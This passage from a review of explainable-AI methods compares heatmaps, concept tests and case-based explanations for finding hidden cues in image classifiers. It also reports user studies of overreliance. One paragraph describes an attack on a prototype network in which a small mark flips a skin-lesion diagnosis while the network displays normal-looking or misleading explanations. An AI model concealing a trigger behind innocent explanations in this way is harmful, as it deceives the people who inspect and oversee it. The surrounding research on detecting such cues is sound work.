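| Attribution method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
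| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often almost as strongly when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better on the normal network. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't establish that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also highlighted it most on normal networks, as expected of a method that tends to draw edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

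TCAV, a concept-based method, works like a probe but also tests whether the network uses the concept in its predictions. An engineer collects images with and without the tag and finds the direction in the activations that separates them. TCAV then measures whether moving slightly in that direction would raise the score for the youngest class. It detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. It also requires the engineer to suspect the tag already. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only concepts unrelated to the cue, they could not distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

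The case-based explanations used influence functions to rank training images by their effect on a prediction. When the test image contained a cue, more of the top-ranked training images for a faulty network contained it too. This held even for the blur, which the other methods missed. But an engineer still had to know which cue to look for and choose a test image that contained it. The top-ranked images also tended to belong to the right class, which could make a faulty network look trustworthy. In a study with 200 participants, only those who knew about the possible cue and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty network.

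### Choosing a test image that can reveal the cue

When every example in a class shares a cue, the engineer can learn little from similar cases about whether the network uses it. Suppose the engineer looks up the neighbours of a tagged X-ray from a young child and finds ten tagged X-rays of young children. Every training image of a young child has the tag, so any ten of them would show it, whether or not the network uses it.

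A tagged X-ray from a sixteen-year-old is a much better test. If the network does not use the tag, the neighbours should be X-rays of older hands without it. If they are tagged X-rays of young children's hands instead, the tag is the most likely reason, because a young child's hand looks different from a sixteen-year-old's.

Dong and colleagues overlook this difficulty when they interpret the neighbours of a cat photograph. They conclude that ear shape is important to the classification because all ten neighbours have triangular ears. But nearly all cats have triangular ears, so ten randomly chosen cats would probably have them too. Their observation that six of the ten neighbours of a blue car are also blue is more informative, since most cars are not blue. How informative a shared feature is depends on how common it is among the cases that the system did not choose.

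### Later tests of hidden cues

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of hidden cues than people can see. They also criticised the earlier measurements, and in one of their tests pure-noise heatmaps scored 0.965 on the measure of finding a known cue, compared with 1 for ideal heatmaps. Such similarity scores are therefore unsuitable for comparing different kinds of explanation.

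Using simple pictures of shapes, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on each cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to predict from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks left out of its training. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Pictures | Hidden cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
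|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Shapes in 3D scenes | Small square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Shapes in 3D scenes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Shapes in 3D scenes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Neither heatmaps nor influential examples were better on both sets of pictures. For the 3D scenes, heatmaps revealed the faulty network almost every time, even for pictures from other classes that did not contain the cue. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

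An engineer could not detect an unknown cue this way, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly that cue, and an engineer who doesn't know the cue can't train such networks. The method in effect probes explanations instead of activations. It shows that the explanations contain the information, but people still need a way to extract it.

Someone can also hide a cue deliberately. Baniecki and Biecek attacked a prototype network, PIP-Net, so that a small mark on a photograph of a skin lesion changed its answer from benign to malignant. In a crude attack, one of the displayed prototypes highlighted the mark, so an alert reader could have noticed it. In a better disguised attack, the network displayed the explanation it would have given without the mark, and in another version it displayed a different, misleading one. These attacks require control over training, but they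 show that a network can display normal-looking prototypes while relying on a hidden cue.

The most dependable check is still to add the cue to an image and see whether the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify their faulty networks. This needs no explanation method, but someone has to think of the cue first, so explanations are most useful here for suggesting what to test.

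### Which method for which question

Cases are more useful than feature attribution or probing for questions about the data. A heatmap of the partridge photograph might have highlighted the feathers correctly without revealing that half the neighbours had the wrong label. Cases also show whether the system had any close precedent. When the cases vote on the answer, they also show which records someone would have to correct or delete to change it. Dong and colleagues recommend cases particularly where individual features mean little, as with pixels.

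Similar past cases are a poor way to show a loan applicant what to change. Similar borrowers who defaulted might share a dozen characteristics with the applicant, only one of which may have affected the decision. Changing the application's entries one at a time and rerunning the network shows which changes alter the decision. When there are too many combinations to try, attribution scores can help decide where to start.

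Cases are also a poor way to find out whether a network has inferred something that nobody entered, such as an applicant's age. The neighbours may be of similar age only because people of the same age have similar incomes and debts. A probe can establish whether the activations carry information about age, and an intervention can then test whether that information affects the prediction.

Combining methods adds information when one method can suggest an explanation that another could disprove. An engineer might notice hospital tags among the neighbours of a misclassified X-ray, use TCAV to test whether the score responds to them, and then erase the tag from the image. If the prediction stays the same, the tag was not necessary for it, even though the neighbours also had tags.

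Two explanations of the same calculation can't be used to check each other in this way. For example, a linear fit's prediction can be split by feature or by case, and both splits add up to the same total by construction, so their agreement is no evidence that the fit describes the network.

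## Whether cases help people judge a prediction

A bank might show its loan officers five similar past borrowers beside each recommendation to help them make better decisions. Researchers have run experiments to test whether neighbours, prototypes and heatmaps improve people's decisions. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

Most studies measure how often people decide correctly with the system's help. Some measure how often people notice its errors, and a few ask people to predict what the system will do. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. If a bank's system is right about 80 loan applications in 100, an officer who always follows it decides 80 correctly but notices none of its 20 errors. An officer who always does the opposite catches all 20 errors but decides only those 20 applications correctly. An officer who knows that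 the system refuses everyone with debts above £10,000 can predict those refusals without knowing whether they are right.

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people trust the system more increases overreliance, but it also leads to more correct decisions if the system is right often enough.

### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to judge whether an image network, ResNet-34, had labelled photographs correctly. For each photograph, participants saw the network's label and its confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, with a different kind for each group. The last group also saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours in the training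 set, measured by distance in the network's own embedding. These neighbours were a post hoc explanation, because the network had not used them to choose the label.

About half of the participants judged the network's labels for ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others judged its labels for dog breeds. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on photographs that the researchers had altered almost invisibly to fool the network. The table shows the average share of correct judgments.

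| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap (from the network's gradients and last layers) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap (the small areas that best preserve the score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

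On ImageNet, participants shown neighbours did best. Their advantage over the GradCAM group was statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over the group shown confidence alone. On dog breeds, participants shown neighbours did significantly worse than those shown confidence alone. No group judging dogs reached the 67% that a person would get by rejecting every label.

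The heatmap made without the network is a useful control. A separate program drew it by finding the most prominent object in the photograph, so it contained no information about how ResNet-34 had chosen the label. Participants did about as well with it as with GradCAM, so they seem to have gained little from whatever GradCAM reveals about the network.

Automatic scores for heatmaps also poorly predicted how useful the heatmaps were. One common score checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap falls on the labelled object. Nguyen and colleagues compared this score and two similar ones with participants' accuracy and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22.

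Before each question, every participant saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training photographs from it, so even the group without an explanation had seen cases. The experiment therefore tested whether similar cases help more than random ones, and on ImageNet the neighbours added 3.6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who used GradCAM 68.0%. This agrees with the main result but adds little to it, because the groups were tiny and each was recruited for its familiarity with the method it used.

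### What the reader can see in the cases

In one question, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a participant who knew neither bird could see that the label was wrong. Heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

Neighbours also helped participants accept correct labels for difficult photographs. For example, close-ups of other hunting dogs made a partly hidden African hunting dog easier to recognise.

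Dog breeds are harder to judge because the differences between them are small. When the label was wrong, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and lay participants could not tell the two apart, so the photographs looked like good evidence for the wrong answer.

Having heard of a breed did not help participants much. Among those shown neighbours, accuracy on dogs was 56.4% for breeds they said they knew and 57.8% for breeds they didn't. On ImageNet, it was 76.5% for familiar categories and 74.3% for unfamiliar ones. Having a general idea of what a Gordon setter is would probably not be enough to tell one from a similar dog. Someone who breeds setters might learn much more from the same three photographs, but the experiment did not test such people.

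Participants who were shown neighbours may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the photographs these participants misjudged when the network's confidence was close to 50%, and found that about 63% of the photographs had debatable ImageNet labels.

### When more trust is worth having

Neighbours made participants more willing to accept labels for dogs, right or wrong. The table separates the two, leaving out the altered photographs.

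| What participants saw | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours improved both figures. On dogs, they added 4.4 points to the share of right labels that participants accepted and took 8.7 points from the share of wrong labels that they rejected. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the network is right. If c is the share of its labels that are right, then

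accuracy = c × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong labels rejected)

With these figures, neighbours lower accuracy on dogs when c is below about 66% and raise it when c is above that.

In ordinary use, the network is right more often than it was in the experiment, and most photographs are easy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results by how common each kind of photograph is in the full collection. Participants shown neighbours, whose results had been among the worst on the experiment's mix of photographs, now had the best result on dogs, at 82.9%. Every other group scored below the 81.1% achieved by a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is at least 50%.

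On ImageNet, reweighted accuracy was 84.8% with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with heatmaps, compared with 80.8% for a similar rule. Heatmaps therefore helped with ordinary photographs of familiar things, although they had made almost no difference in the original mix.

Average accuracy can be high even when people miss many of the errors. The participants shown neighbours accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels for dogs. In a system that screens scans for tumours, a missed error may do far more harm than a needless second look, so its designers should care more about the share of wrong labels people accept than about overall accuracy.

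### Lists that cannot disagree

Nguyen and colleagues took all three neighbours from the class that the network had predicted, so every photograph had the predicted label, even if it looked wrong, as the lorikeets did.

Showing only cases from the predicted class can hide evidence against the prediction. Nakata and colleagues' system called one partridge a ruffed grouse when five of its neighbours were labelled "ruffed grouse" and five "partridge". A reader shown only the grouse could not have known that the vote was tied. The complete list of cases from a nearest-neighbour vote automatically includes those from other classes, while a post hoc explanation includes them only if it is designed to.

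Giang Nguyen and other colleagues later showed people neighbours from several of the network's most probable classes. In their experiment, this reduced overreliance, and people decided more accurately than with neighbours from the predicted class alone. Disagreement may not be the only reason, since people also see what the right answer looks like if the right class is among those shown.

### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

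Photographs let readers use their eyes, but rows of figures don't. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to approve or reject loan applications. One group had no help. Another saw the system's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests, which was 83%. The other four groups saw all this and one kind of explanation:

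- the three most similar past applications, with the differing entries highlighted
- feature attribution scores from SHAP
- a rule that nearly always leads the system to the same prediction
- three counterfactuals, or altered applications that would get the opposite prediction

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus when they were right. The system was right about five of the second eight. Cau and Spano included more errors than the system's stated accuracy would suggest so that they could study overreliance.

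None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly. Counterfactuals came closest, with p = 0.015 against a threshold of 0.01. Their estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of a correct decision to about 60%. SHAP scores had a slightly smaller estimated effect, with p = 0.035. Similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, agreement with the system or how difficult people found the task. Cau and Spano chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

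The system's stated confidence mattered much more. High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with the system by about 3.4, but two of the four high-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. Across all conditions, participants accepted 77% of the wrong predictions and 69% of the right ones. They decided correctly 52% of the time and would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

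Cau and Spano also expected people who enjoy hard thinking to make better use of explanations, but they found no difference in accuracy between these people and the rest.

The similar applications and the counterfactuals were displayed in nearly the same way, as three rows resembling the applicant with the differences highlighted. But every counterfactual row had the opposite prediction, so participants had to consider what could have changed the answer. The similar applications often gave no such prompt, and Cau and Spano had worried that people would just follow the majority prediction among the three.

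A follow-up analysis of the counterfactuals tentatively supports this reading. It estimates their effect on the log-odds of a correct decision at 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the system is right. If the 0.87 applies to wrong predictions, as the description suggests, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of rejecting an error and made almost no difference when the system was right. Cau and Spano instead interpret the results as evidence that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct predictions. They also found that people considered counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, so the explanation people find clearest may not be the most useful one.

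### Why studies of overreliance disagree

Other experiments with tables and text found a clearer effect of similar cases, but not always in the same direction. In 2023 Valerie Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or to identify someone's profession from a short biography. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that similar cases were the only explanations that improved overall performance in either task. In the income task, people shown feature attributions did worse on average than people with no AI help.

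However, Cau and colleagues found in an earlier stock-trading experiment that when the system was wrong but reported high confidence, people followed it more often if they saw similar cases than if they saw feature scores or rules. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found a more general problem in language tasks, where explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

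A likely reason the income and loan studies disagree is that they showed different information about the neighbours. The error rate can't explain the difference, because the system was right 62.5% of the time in both. When Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley reconstructed the income task, they showed each neighbour's true income group beside the system's prediction for that person. A reader could see that the system had been wrong about someone similar, or that a similar person had a different outcome. Cau and Spano showed only the system's predictions for the similar applications, so a reader could check whether the system was consistent but not whether it was right.

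This explanation is a hypothesis, since the studies also differ in their subject, their participants and the number of neighbours. An experimenter could easily test it by showing two groups the same neighbours, but giving one group the true outcomes and the other only the predictions. The difference also matters to the bank, because the system's approval of a past borrower is evidence of how the system behaves, not of whether similar borrowers repay.

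In the photograph and loan experiments, the predictions came from ResNet-34 and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), respectively, and the neighbours played no part in them. These results therefore don't show how well people would judge a system whose neighbours vote on the prediction. In such a system, the list of neighbours would also show how close the vote was.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

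Prototype networks use the prototypes they display to make predictions, but people can still find their explanations convincing when the predictions are wrong. *HIVE* (2021) reports experiments with nearly 1,000 participants on explanations from two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

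In another task, participants saw four possible answers with an explanation for each and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so the explanations were somewhat useful but not enough for people to choose reliably. Participants also disagreed with the similarities that the two prototype networks computed between parts of photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated the same mismatch by altering images, while this study measured it with ordinary ones.

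*HIVE* may underestimate what people can do with prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE*'s questionnaires hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, although many of these networks compare an image with all their prototypes together. Without the activations, participants could not tell a strong match from a weak one. The paper also argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. These objections apply mainly to the similarity ratings. The concern about persuasive errors remains, because a prototype display in a real product could leave out the same information.

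In 2023, Kenny and colleagues tested whether marking the matching parts of two photographs helps people spot errors. Their method draws boxes around the matching regions. The 163 participants rated their agreement with each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They rated 24 wrong labels, half with boxes and half without, and a few correct labels that served as attention checks.

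Most participants recognised most of the errors, with average ratings below 2 for the boxed images. The boxes had no consistent effect across all the images. An apparent effect in one group of participants reversed in the other, because one set of images was more ambiguous. Kenny and colleagues then picked out four labels from that set that people had rated as fairly correct. These averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

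This is weak evidence, because Kenny and colleagues chose the four images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.036. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The direction still deserves attention, because the boxes made wrong labels look slightly more correct. One of these images showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". Kenny and colleagues reasonably argue that the higher rating makes sense, since the box showed that the network had responded to real lemons. Understanding an error this way teaches people something about the network, but it could also make them more likely to accept a wrong label when their task is to catch it.

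### Predicting what a system will do

An explanation can also teach people how a system behaves, so that they can predict its behavior later. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes a study by Greta Warren and colleagues in which people learned about blood alcohol levels from examples, then made predictions for new examples without seeing any explanations. They were right 63.6% of the time if they had seen counterfactuals during the lesson, 61.4% if they had seen explanations of the cause, and 59.0% if they had seen neither, so the gains were small.

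Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested whether prototypes help people foresee failures in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their system learned to drive a simulated racing car by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It chooses actions by comparing the current view with its prototypes, one typical view for each kind of action, such as braking or turning left.

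Two groups of 25 people predicted, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in ten situations, all on the normal track, and both groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which had new kinds of road and red obstacles. Vamshi and Yang report that people with prototypes came closer to predicting these failures, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. They give neither a significance test nor a number for the difference.

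The car failed in all the unfamiliar situations and none of the familiar ones. Participants could therefore do well by noticing that a road looked different from the prototypes, without understanding how the car chose its actions. That is useful, but it doesn't show that they could predict a failure on a normal-looking road. The text about millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident in the car.

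In some other studies, participants only match an explanation to a picture. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate particular parts of a network. These pictures can serve as prototypes when nobody is allowed to see the training data, as with medical records, but they are not cases because they record no real example or outcome. Participants chose which of two explanations fitted an ImageNet photograph. They picked the one based on the network's most strongly activated classes over one based on random classes 73% of the time.

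Borycki and colleagues compare this with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods, EPIC and InfoDisent, but the comparison is unreliable. They don't report how many people took part, and the spread they give for InfoDisent is too small to come from individual yes-or-no answers, so the figures may not measure the same thing. Accuracy was lower for bird species, which fits the difficulty people had with dog breeds.

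The preference survey by Borycki and colleagues also has inconsistent results. People ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3. ProDG did best with an average of 1.85, just ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95, and EPIC came last at 2.20. They report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but not between ProDG and EPIC, which are further apart. The test they name can't give that result, because it uses the same threshold for every pair. Even a sound result would show only that people liked the pictures or could match them, not that they could detect the network's errors.

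### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers often rely on automatic scores instead. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether language models could replace human participants. They adapted five published experiments into written tasks, gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and ranked the explanations by the models' results. They compared each ranking with the one from the human participants.

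They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all models and experiments was 0.65. For Chen's income task, the average was 0.67, and all 14 models had a positive correlation. A positive correlation is easy to get on this task, because it compared only three conditions and half of their possible orders give one. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine swapped one adjacent pair.

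The ranking of the conditions in the original human study is uncertain, because not every difference between them was significant. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the models in the control condition were given no prediction from the system. A model that did better with similar cases may have benefited partly from the prediction that came with them.

The agreement was highest, at 0.76, for a 2000 experiment on film recommendations, which asked people how likely they were to see a film after reading an explanation. The most persuasive explanations showed how similar viewers had rated the film. Based on these scores, language models seem more dependable for judging how persuasive an explanation is than for judging whether it helps people decide correctly, though five experiments are too few to be sure.

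In the biography task, the models identified professions so well without explanations that explanations could improve their performance very little, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. Lay participants could not tell dog breeds apart, so photographs of dogs misled them. A model that can tell the breeds apart may not make the same mistake. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley recommend using the models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.
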